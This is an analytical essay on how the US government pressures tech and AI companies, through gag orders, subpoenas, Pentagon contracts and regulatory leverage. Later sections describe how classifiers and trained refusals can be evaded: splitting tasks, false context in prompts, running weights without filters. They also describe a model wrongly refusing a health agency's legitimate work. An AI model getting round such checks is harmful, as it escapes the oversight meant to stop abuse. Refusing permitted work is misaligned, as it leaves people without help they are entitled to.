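Like Yahoo, a company under a gag order cannot win customers by resisting, because the public does not know about the demand. For the same reason, complying does not drive customers away, prompt protests from employees outside the small group handling the demand, or lead investors to question the company's privacy promises. Resisting therefore brings legal bills and no public credit, while complying does the company little harm unless the secret comes out later.

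Gag orders can also keep companies from correcting misinformed legislative staff. Kenneth Carter, a lawyer for Cloudflare, wrote in 2017 that a congressional aide he met in 2014 had insisted the FBI could not send Cloudflare an NSL, and had read the statute aloud to prove it. Cloudflare had already received NSLs, but Carter was not allowed to say so.

Secrecy can also help a company a little, because an administration cannot easily rally the public against a firm for refusing a demand without revealing the demand. Officials could still retaliate quietly, for instance by withholding a contract and giving another reason.

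### Ways to resist under a gag

One way around a gag order is a warrant canary, a regular statement that a company has received no secret demands. If the statement disappears, readers can infer that the company has received one. Reddit's canary disappeared from its transparency report in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment. No American court has decided whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a canary that has become false. Even if the government cannot, a canary does not reveal whether the demand concerned a terrorist or a senator. It also works only once, so it is useless to a large company that gets secret demands every year.

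Sealed litigation does more, because a judge can block the demand. Other companies can also support the challenger. In the Ninth Circuit's 2022 case, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Facebook filed a brief, although the public could not know whom they were supporting. But sealed cases are slow to produce public pressure. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented CREDO and Cloudflare, CREDO could not identify itself publicly until November 2016, more than three years after receiving the letters in that case. A company willing to risk contempt might get an open hearing sooner, since the review statute preserves any right to one in contempt proceedings.

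The statute's list of people a company may tell about an NSL includes neither Congress nor inspectors general, so a company that wanted to report an abusive NSL to them would need the FBI's permission. An FBI that was abusing its power would be unlikely to give it. The FBI must report all its NSL requests to four congressional committees twice a year, but this leaves lawmakers relying on the agency they are supposed to check.

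Inspectors general can uncover abuse without a company's help. In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 FBI investigative files and found that 17 of them contained possible NSL violations the bureau had not reported. Congress had ordered the review, which covered letters from 2003 to 2005. The review led to tighter controls, but too late to protect the people whose records the FBI had already collected.

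The most dependable protection is not to have the records. An NSL covers only records in a company's "custody or possession", so a company does not have to start collecting information to satisfy one. In 2016, a grand jury subpoena that came with a gag order required the maker of the messaging app Signal to provide information about two phone numbers. The company complied, but it could provide only the time one account was created and the date it last connected.

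An AI company could do something similar by deleting conversations promptly and letting people use its model without giving their names. It would still need payment records, which could identify paying customers. It would also have to delete conversations it might want to keep for training and for catching dangerous users.

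## Informal requests and voluntary cooperation

The Lavabit, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo cases are well known because the companies refused government demands. Companies that comply attract less attention, so the famous cases make refusal look more common than it is. Officials often get what they want through informal pressure (a request or threat without a legal order) or through a weak legal demand that a company could contest but doesn't.

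### The telephone companies after September 11

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' international communications, along with bulk records of their domestic calls, without the court orders that FISA required. The NSA had no order to serve on the telephone companies, so it asked them to help. According to a draft report by the agency's inspector general, which leaked in 2013, two companies had already offered to help. Three companies eventually gave the NSA access to about 81 percent of calls into and out of the country.

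The companies received regular letters stating that the president had authorized the program and that the attorney general considered it lawful. After the Justice Department refused to certify the program in March 2004, one letter cited the White House counsel's judgment instead, according to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report. A careful lawyer at a telephone company should have noticed the change, but there is no public evidence that any company stopped helping.

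The New York Times exposed the program in December 2005, and customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies. In July 2006, a federal judge let the leading case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, go forward. But the 2008 law that created Section 702 also required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received one of these written assurances, even if the surveillance had been illegal. The judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

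Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency, and that companies would hesitate to help in the next one if customers could sue them. That is a reasonable defense of what the companies did in the first weeks after the attacks, but the immunity covered more than five years. The threat of damages had given companies a financial reason to insist on a court order. After 2008, a company that helped a president could expect that Congress might protect it if the public found out.

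### Qwest's refusal and Joseph Nacchio's claim

USA Today reported in May 2006 that Qwest, which provided local telephone service in 14 mostly western states, had refused to give its customers' call records to the NSA without a court order. The NSA reportedly told Qwest that its competitors were cooperating and suggested that it could lose classified contracts if it refused. Qwest proposed that the agency ask the surveillance court for approval, but the agency declined. The refusal prevented the NSA from getting Qwest's records, but the program continued without them.

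Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, claimed that the government had punished the company for refusing an NSA request. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he said the agency made the request at a meeting on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. He said he thought it was illegal, and that after he turned it down, the NSA withheld contracts that Qwest had expected to win.

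By the time these papers became public, a jury had convicted Nacchio of 19 counts of insider trading. In early 2001 he had sold about $52 million of Qwest stock while concealing that the company would probably miss its revenue targets. He argued that he had been optimistic about Qwest because he knew about secret government contracts. The trial judge excluded much of the classified evidence. An appeals panel found no error in this, because an executive who knows both good and bad secret news may not trade on either. The panel ordered a new trial over a different issue, but the full appeals court reinstated the conviction in 2009, and Nacchio went to prison.

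No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated. Nacchio had an obvious motive to claim that it had, and companies lose contracts for many reasons. The USA Today report gives his claim some support, though it concerned a later request. The jury convicted Nacchio over his stock sales, and the record does not support the popular story that the government imprisoned him for protecting his customers. Still, other executives could see that Qwest got nothing for refusing and that the companies that cooperated got immunity.

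### The removal of apps that reported immigration agents

On October 2, 2025, the Justice Department demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an iPhone app for anonymously reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Within hours, Apple and Google had blocked downloads of such apps, Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Attorney General Pam Bondi said ICEBlock put agents at risk. According to DW, officials said a gunman who killed two detainees in an attack on an ICE building in Dallas that September had used similar apps beforehand.

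Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) reports that it gave a lawmaker the same explanation a year later. Google said the Justice Department had not contacted it before it acted, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* (2025). It justified removing one app, Red Dot, by treating ICE agents as a vulnerable group (404 Media's *Google Calls ICE Agents a Vulnerable Group, Removes ICE-Spotting App ‘Red Dot’*). If Google's account is accurate, officials may have needed to pressure only Apple to get the result they wanted from both companies.

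Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations, and Facebook disabled a group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland." The safety argument is weaker for an app that collects videos than for one that shows where agents are now.

Apple had fought the FBI in court in 2016 over a single phone, but this time it complied the same day, without a court order. One difference is that removing an app takes almost no work and does not weaken Apple's own product. An AI company could close a critic's account just as easily.

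### When persuasion becomes coercion

Officials may criticize a company or try to persuade it, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten it into suppressing someone else's speech. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance regulator, told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. It held that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly," a line that the *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) quotes.

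Courts decide whether a request is coercive by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. None of these is decisive by itself. A polite request from the attorney general, who can investigate the company, could therefore be coercive, but a judge would want more evidence than the official's title.

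People who lose access to a platform often cannot get a court to decide whether officials coerced it. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms. The plaintiffs needed to connect particular officials to the removal of particular posts and show that similar removals were likely in the future. The connection was hard to prove because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials.

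The creators of the Chicago group and Eyes Up had better evidence when they sued in February 2026. Goldman explains in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that Facebook and Apple had earlier reviewed the material and found that it met their rules. The companies reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials publicly took credit. Judge Jorge Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred any action, "formal or informal," to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group. On November 12, 2026, the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to *VICTORY*, a statement by FIRE, the free-speech organization that brought the case.

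That was a real win, but it took more than a year from the removals to the permanent injunction, and it depended on officials boasting, which Bondi did on Fox News, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). If an official asked quietly, the next plaintiff would be in the same position as those in *Murthy*. This would be a particular problem with AI companies because they routinely close accounts for breaking their usage policies, so a dissident who lost access to a chatbot might have no way to learn that the White House had contacted the company first.

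The company would know whether officials coerced it, but Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos* reports that neither Facebook nor Apple was a party to the case. A company that complies has usually lost very little, and suing would start the conflict it complied to avoid. It would also have to argue that officials coerced it, which is awkward if it has told the public, as Apple did, that it acted for safety reasons. A company that refuses and is harmed as a result has much more reason to sue, and Anthropic later won a retaliation ruling that relied partly on *Vullo*.

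### Subpoenas for the names of government critics

The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies from volunteering customer records to the government, except in emergencies. An administrative subpoena allows them to disclose records such as a user's name, address, login times and payment details. Like a National Security Letter, it needs no judge's approval, but the agency has to go to court to enforce it if the company declines. These subpoenas usually come without a gag order, so the company can also warn the user.

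The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, sent Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord hundreds of these subpoenas to identify people who criticized ICE or reported where its agents were, according to Frenkel and Isaac (2026) in the New York Times. Government officials told the reporters that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of the subpoenas. Some of the companies notified users and gave them 10 to 14 days to challenge the subpoena in court.

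The known cases show how differently companies responded, and how much one company's response could vary:

| Company | Whose data DHS wanted | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest | Complied in May 2025 | DHS got the data |
| Google | A man who had emailed criticism to a government lawyer | Notified him | DHS withdrew after he went to court |
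| Meta | Accounts tracking ICE in Pennsylvania | Objected, then notified the users | DHS withdrew after a court challenge |
| Reddit | 11 accounts critical of ICE | Objected | DHS withdrew all three subpoenas |
| PayPal/Venmo | A racial justice group in Minnesota | Complied within 13 days | DHS got the data |
| T-Mobile | A Minnesota journalist and others | Complied the same day | DHS got the data |

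In the Pennsylvania case, EFF found that Meta privately told ICE on September 19, 2025, that the agency lacked "statutory authorization" for the request. Two weeks later, Meta still told the users it would comply unless they showed within ten days that they had gone to court. The users found lawyers at the ACLU, and DHS withdrew the subpoenas in January, two days after a hearing. If they had missed Meta's email, the company might have handed over their names in response to a demand it believed was unlawful.

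EFF compiled a list of 15 DHS subpoenas in August 2026. DHS withdrew ten, companies disclosed data in response to three, and two were unresolved. Five of the withdrawals followed a court challenge, and the list includes no case in which DHS persisted until a judge ruled in its favor. The true rate of withdrawal is almost certainly far lower than ten in 15, because these subpoenas usually become public when a user is warned and sues, or when a company reports its own objection. Cases in which a company complies without telling anyone are unlikely to reach the list.

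DHS also had a reason to withdraw its subpoenas. Steve Loney, an ACLU lawyer who represented some of the users, told Frenkel and Isaac that avoiding a ruling let the department keep issuing them. A withdrawal did not always end the matter for the user. A few weeks after Google notified the man who had sent the critical email, federal agents visited him, according to the ACLU of Pennsylvania. When he dropped his case in February 2026, he said he had no assurance that the government would not investigate him again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

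Prosecutors then turned to grand juries. For two of the ten withdrawn entries on EFF's list, a grand jury subpoena replaced the original. The Intercept (2026) reported that Reddit had until April 14 to give a grand jury in Washington data on a user whom ICE had failed to identify for more than a month. Grand juries work in secret, judges presume that their investigations are legitimate, and a company that ignores their subpoenas risks contempt. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* reported that prosecutors directed the companies to deliver some of the records to an ICE office.

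Some people have resisted these subpoenas too. In May 2026, prosecutors dropped one for the YouTube account data of the journalists Don Lemon and Georgia Fort, six weeks after its date (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Reporters’ YouTube accounts subpoenaed; orders later dropped* (2026)). In a class action unsealed in late November, the ACLU says that the government has issued dozens of these subpoenas and that it moved to grand juries because users and companies were resisting the administrative subpoenas. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that a judge will hear arguments on January 6, 2027. If the ACLU is right, the earlier objections delayed the government but also led it to use a stronger tool.

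Users, rather than the companies, brought nearly all of these challenges. But in April 2017, Twitter itself sued DHS over a subpoena for the name behind an account critical of immigration policy, and DHS withdrew the subpoena the next day. A public suit by a large company protects users who cannot find a lawyer in ten days, but it also risks a conflict with the administration.

### What compliance rates can show

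Companies' transparency reports give the share of government demands that produced at least some data. For years, Google and Meta have reported shares above 80 percent for the United States. In the second half of 2025, the share was 83 percent for OpenAI, counting only requests for conversations, and 41 percent for Anthropic, counting requests of all kinds. Anthropic received too few requests for the difference to show whether it resists more than OpenAI.

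These shares show that companies normally comply, as they should if most demands come from proper investigations of fraud or violence. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company would resist an abusive demand, because a company that successfully resists a request for a year of messages and hands over only one login time still counts as having produced some data.

Abusive demands can also be hard to detect among ordinary ones. Google received 28,622 subpoenas and Meta 14,520 in the first half of 2025, according to EFF's *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026), and neither separated them by type. If 400 of those had sought the names of government critics, they would have made up less than 1 percent of the total, and the companies could have complied with all of them or none without noticeably changing their overall rates. Reddit appears to be the only company that reports DHS subpoenas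 separately. It received 21 in the second half of 2025 and described most of them as routine, which makes its objection to three of them much more informative than an overall percentage.

Transparency reports on demands for data also leave out requests to remove an app or close an account, so Apple's decision to take down ICEBlock would not change its disclosure rate.

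## Usage policies: contract terms, technical controls and trained refusals

A company sees the request when investigators ask for a user's records, but an agency with its own access to an AI model can misuse it without asking the company for anything. The company can try to prevent this by writing limits into the contract, running software that blocks or reports forbidden uses, or training the model to refuse them. Contract limits help only if the company learns of a breach, and the software helps only while the company controls it. Trained refusals stay in the model after delivery, but the model can misjudge a request, and the government may be able to train the refusals away.

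### The "any lawful use" term

In a January 9, 2026, strategy memo for the Department of War, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

The term matters for legal uses, since the law already forbids the others. For example, Pentagon agencies have bought Americans' location and browsing data without warrants, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers approved its purchases, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans even if it was legal. Under an "any lawful use" term, analysts could use a model to turn purchased data into profiles of millions of people unless a law prohibited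 it.

xAI accepted the term early. A source identified it in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) as the company that was willing to accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Days later, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported a signed agreement on that standard.

Google followed in April. Its deal allows the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its Gemini models, including in classified settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Information, which broke the story, reported that the agreement includes a sentence on mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, for which the system "should not be used" unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control." Reuters could not verify The Information's report.

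That sentence may not be binding, because it says "should not," and lawyers who want to create a binding duty usually write "shall not." Its condition about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, so the Pentagon could surveil the whole country as long as a person supervised. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

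By May, eight companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the department had disclosed almost nothing else about the terms, and asked whether they were the same for every company.

### The contract language OpenAI published

OpenAI has published more of its terms than xAI or Google. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted on February 28, lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract itself lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes," and most of the limits that follow refer to existing law or the Pentagon's own policy.

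The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. No American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out, and the Pentagon's directive on them requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." If the Pentagon decided that a commander had exercised enough judgment by switching a weapon on, the contract would not clearly forbid the system from directing it after that.

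The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which did not exclude monitoring under some constraint. After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on March 2. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services.

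These additions were an improvement because they addressed purchased data, the most obvious gap. But Jake Laperruque argued in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could undo much of their value. Agencies that collect data in bulk usually describe the Americans in it as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without, by its own account, deliberately tracking any of them.

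The meaning of "surveillance" is also unclear. The government has long maintained that the word covers only the collection of data, so an analyst who searches a database the government already holds is not conducting surveillance. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to using a model to compile dossiers on citizens. OpenAI could answer that the new language also mentions "use" of purchased data and forbids "tracking" and "monitoring." That is the more natural reading, but the published text defines none of these words.

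Other parts of the contract might define them. OpenAI and the Pentagon did not release the full document, and OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, told a critic that she was not obliged to share its language. The Intercept quoted the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thought OpenAI might have known its red lines were "fake." He also thought the company and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently. In that case, OpenAI might not discover the disagreement until after the Pentagon had used the model in a way the company thought it had prohibited.

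### Who decides what is lawful

When a contract allows any lawful use, the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. A Pentagon agency would usually ask its general counsel. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can settle the question for the whole executive branch. An executive order that President Trump signed in February 2025 makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on federal employees. That same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

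Laperruque recalls that in 2001 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote memos approving dragnet surveillance of Americans. The government later withdrew them as unsound, but until then officials treated them as law. Under a contract that permitted all lawful uses, the government would have considered that surveillance permitted. The executive branch has also never published its reasons for thinking it can buy location data without a warrant, and no independent court has ruled on the purchases.

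A company could sue the government over a disputed use, but it would first have to learn of the use and then obtain enough classified evidence to argue its case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology. If OpenAI discovered a breach, its remedy would be to end the contract.

A president could also change the rules the contract refers to. OpenAI says its contract preserves the surveillance and weapons rules of early 2026 even if the government later loosens them. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 25, 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" with no date. A government lawyer would argue that "applicable" means the rules in force at the time of use.

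Pentagon policy is much easier to change than a statute. Hegseth's January memo called for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, and Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify it.

### The purchasing clause for other agencies

The "any lawful use" term nearly spread well beyond the military. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, proposed a standard clause for buying AI. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It also provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies."

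The ban on refusals would have covered software as well as contract terms. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), it would have limited companies' use of filters to block lawful answers. The draft did not require retraining a model or altering its weights, so a company could apparently have kept the refusals it had trained into its model. It was less clear whether those refusals would have breached the contract.

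After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version on June 17 that dropped both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government could use a model only for the purposes in the contract or order, and only with the features the company sold commercially. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could no longer cite the clause as permission to use it for surveillance.

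GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation," a policy that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). A company that wants to keep a limit on use would therefore be safer negotiating it into the contract's scope than relying on its standard usage policy.

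Officials can still put pressure on a company by suspending a model at any time or testing it for "unsolicited ideological content," a phrase the clause leaves vague. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, who welcomed the final version but thought it still left some room for an official to try to "force the hand of a vendor."

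### What a company can see and block

A company does not have to trust its customer if it can watch what the customer does. Anthropic and OpenAI set up their classified work very differently:

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor | OpenAI provides it through the cloud and runs the safety stack |
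| Monitoring | Software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
| Blocking | The monitoring software cannot intervene | OpenAI's safety stack can enforce its limits |
| Company staff | They respond to the Pentagon's feedback | Cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government |

A safety stack is the set of filters, classifiers (usually smaller models that label prompts or answers as acceptable or forbidden) and monitoring that a company runs around a model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes stop it, but Claude Gov's monitoring cannot stop it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations and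 some intelligence collection.

An agency could therefore use Claude Gov to profile American protesters without Anthropic noticing. The company might hear about it from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower, but even asking questions can harm it. When an Anthropic executive spoke to a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited it as one reason to treat the company as a security risk. Anthropic had not tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

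OpenAI's arrangement is better in theory. The company promises not to supply a model without guardrails, and its classifiers could flag a request to rank protesters by influence. OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because it will not install them on "edge" devices such as drones. This restriction makes it harder to build a drone that works without a connection. It does less to prevent a model in a data center from choosing targets and sending those targets to drones over a network, so the classifiers and staff would have to detect that use.

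A prompt that asks for a summary of 50 people's travel looks much the same to a classifier whether those people are foreign spies or American journalists, and the classifier cannot check whether a judge approved the search. Users can also break a forbidden project into tasks that look harmless individually. OpenAI's staff with security clearances might recognize the pattern, but the Pentagon has about three million military and civilian personnel, far more than a few engineers could watch.

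OpenAI's control also depends on the government's cooperation. Classified networks do not connect to the public internet, so to monitor them the company needs software inside the network and employees with security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw. An employee who saw something alarming could not lawfully describe it to the press, or even to an OpenAI executive without the right clearance.

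If the Pentagon switched off OpenAI's classifiers or expelled its staff, the company would probably know that it had lost access and could object, stop supplying new models or end the contract. Anthropic might get no such warning of a breach of Claude Gov's terms, so OpenAI's arrangement is the stronger of the two if it works as the company describes. But the contract language OpenAI published does not mention its discretion over the safety stack. If a classifier blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful, the department could argue that OpenAI was denying it something it had paid for.

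The difference between contract terms and technical controls becomes smaller if the government holds the model weights. Filters and classifiers are separate programs, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. In its statement, OpenAI promises control over the safety stack but does not mention a power to shut the model down, and a cloud deployment still puts the weights on a server. If that server belongs to a contractor that sides with the government, ending the contract might end the government's legal right to the model without stopping the model from running.

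A company that keeps more control over its AI also gives the government more reason to fear interference. Michael justified the action against Anthropic partly by warning that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic could not do this. OpenAI would find this defense harder to make, because it advertises its ability to update its classifiers.

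A company without technical control can still withhold its next model. Hegseth's memo called for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so a company that had learned of a reason to insist on its terms would often have a chance to do so.

### Refusals trained into the model

A trained refusal is part of the model, so it works even on an isolated network where nobody from the company is watching. It therefore comes closest to replacing the soldier or official who would once have refused an order.

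Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules that bear on abuses of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely forbids the model to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, remain accountable to courts, elections and the press, and are acting openly. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI commits not to allow their use for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI applies these principles to all its deployments, whereas some of Anthropic's specialized models do not fit its constitution.

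Models do not reliably follow their rules. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people asked either another person or a language model to report die rolls for them, with more money for higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the human helpers refused, while the models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but did not eliminate it. In a public contest that Andy Zou and colleagues described the same year, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

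Neither test involved a government trying to seize power, and newer models may well do better. Lying about a die is a trivial offense, and companies train their models hardest against the most serious ones. But the contest's success rate of about 3 percent should worry anyone relying on refusals, because a government could keep trying. A company can close the account of a customer who makes hundreds of suspicious attempts, but Anthropic would not see those attempts on Claude Gov.

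A government can also control the information a model receives. A soldier can see that a crowd is unarmed, but a model may have only the description in its prompt. An agency could write in the prompt that the people on a list are foreign agents and that a court has approved the search. Refusals should therefore work better against an openly described coup than against surveillance, which mostly consists of ordinary tasks such as matching names and summarizing messages.

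If the model still refuses, the government can fine-tune it, provided it has the weights and staff, or choose a different model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that resemble real work before using it, so they could discover its refusals and reject it. Hegseth's memo ordered tests of "model objectivity" and made them a main criterion for buying models. A company that trains its model to refuse more may therefore lose sales. The D.C. Circuit has also accepted that a company's power to shape a model's behavior can itself be a supply-chain risk.

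Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model that cannot confirm who is asking may treat those questions as a threat. According to the court, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work, and nothing in the record showed that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome.

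The CDC noticed the refusals because they interrupted its work, and the company changed the system for it. That was the right result for a health agency. An agency with worse intentions could make the same complaint, and the company would have to judge whether the agency's explanation was true. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the CDC's trouble in their case against Anthropic. A company deciding how readily its model should refuse therefore also has to consider how an administration might use a mistaken refusal against it.

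## What the federal government can withhold from an AI company

A president who cannot legally force an AI company to cooperate can still harm its business if it refuses. A frontier AI company sells to federal agencies and their contractors, needs permits for its data centers and visas for its foreign researchers, and depends on chips whose export the government controls. Officials make decisions about all of these for ordinary reasons, so they can punish a company without admitting it. They can also reward a company that cooperates, for instance with a faster permit or a tariff exemption.

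The speeds and costs in this table are rough estimates. The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, and the SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares.

| Power | Legal basis | Who decides | How fast | Possible cost | Can a court review it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Procurement law | Agencies, sometimes on the president's orders | Days | Direct federal sales | Sometimes, within weeks |
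| Security clearances | Executive orders | Agency security officials | Days | Classified work | Almost never |
| Pressure on contractors and cloud providers | Supply-chain laws, contract clauses or a bare threat | Defense secretary, other agency heads | Hours | Large commercial customers, rented computers | Sometimes, but customers may leave first |
| Export licenses for chips and models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | Days | Foreign data centers, foreign customers, sales of a new model | Rarely |
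| Data center permits and federal land | Environmental and public-land laws | Environmental Protection Agency, Army Corps of Engineers, Interior and Energy Departments | Months | Delayed computing capacity | Usually too late |
| Merger review and antitrust | Clayton and Sherman Acts | Justice Department, FTC | A month for a first review, years for a lawsuit | A blocked deal or partnership | Yes, though a deal may collapse first |
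| Consumer-protection investigation | FTC Act | FTC | Weeks for a demand, years for a case | Legal fees, limits on products | Partly |
| Securities review or investigation | Securities laws of 1933 and 1934 | SEC | Weeks | A delayed share sale | Usually too late |
| Visas | Immigration and Nationality Act | Homeland Security and State Departments | Days to months | Researchers | For broad policies, but rarely for one person |
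| Tariffs | Trade Expansion Act of 1962 and other trade laws | President, usually after an investigation | Months | More expensive servers | Usually too late |
| Criminal investigation | Federal criminal law | Justice Department | Weeks for subpoenas | Legal fees, worried executives and customers | Rarely before charges |

The administration has openly used only a few of these powers against an AI company that refused it. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth pressed defense contractors to drop it. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models that June, reportedly because of a security flaw. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also disclosed an FTC inquiry, but an inquiry is not evidence of retaliation.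 Officials could also use permits, merger review, visas, tariffs or a criminal investigation to punish a frontier AI company for refusing a demand, but there is no public evidence that they have done so.

The government's most useful powers for punishing a company are the ones courts hardly review. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that decisions about security clearances belong mainly to the executive branch. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Antitrust law is less useful for punishing a company because the government generally has to persuade a judge before it can block a merger.

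A penalty can also do much more harm than its dollar cost suggests. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that the government approved 219 people for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions, after a judge blocked an earlier $100,000 fee. Paying the new fee for all 219 people would cost Anthropic about $23 million, or roughly three hours of its revenue, but losing them would be much worse. The administration has also proposed ending the 60-day period in which foreign workers can stay in the country after losing a job, which would give foreign researchers more reason to avoid an employer in conflict with the president.

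### Direct sales and contractors' business

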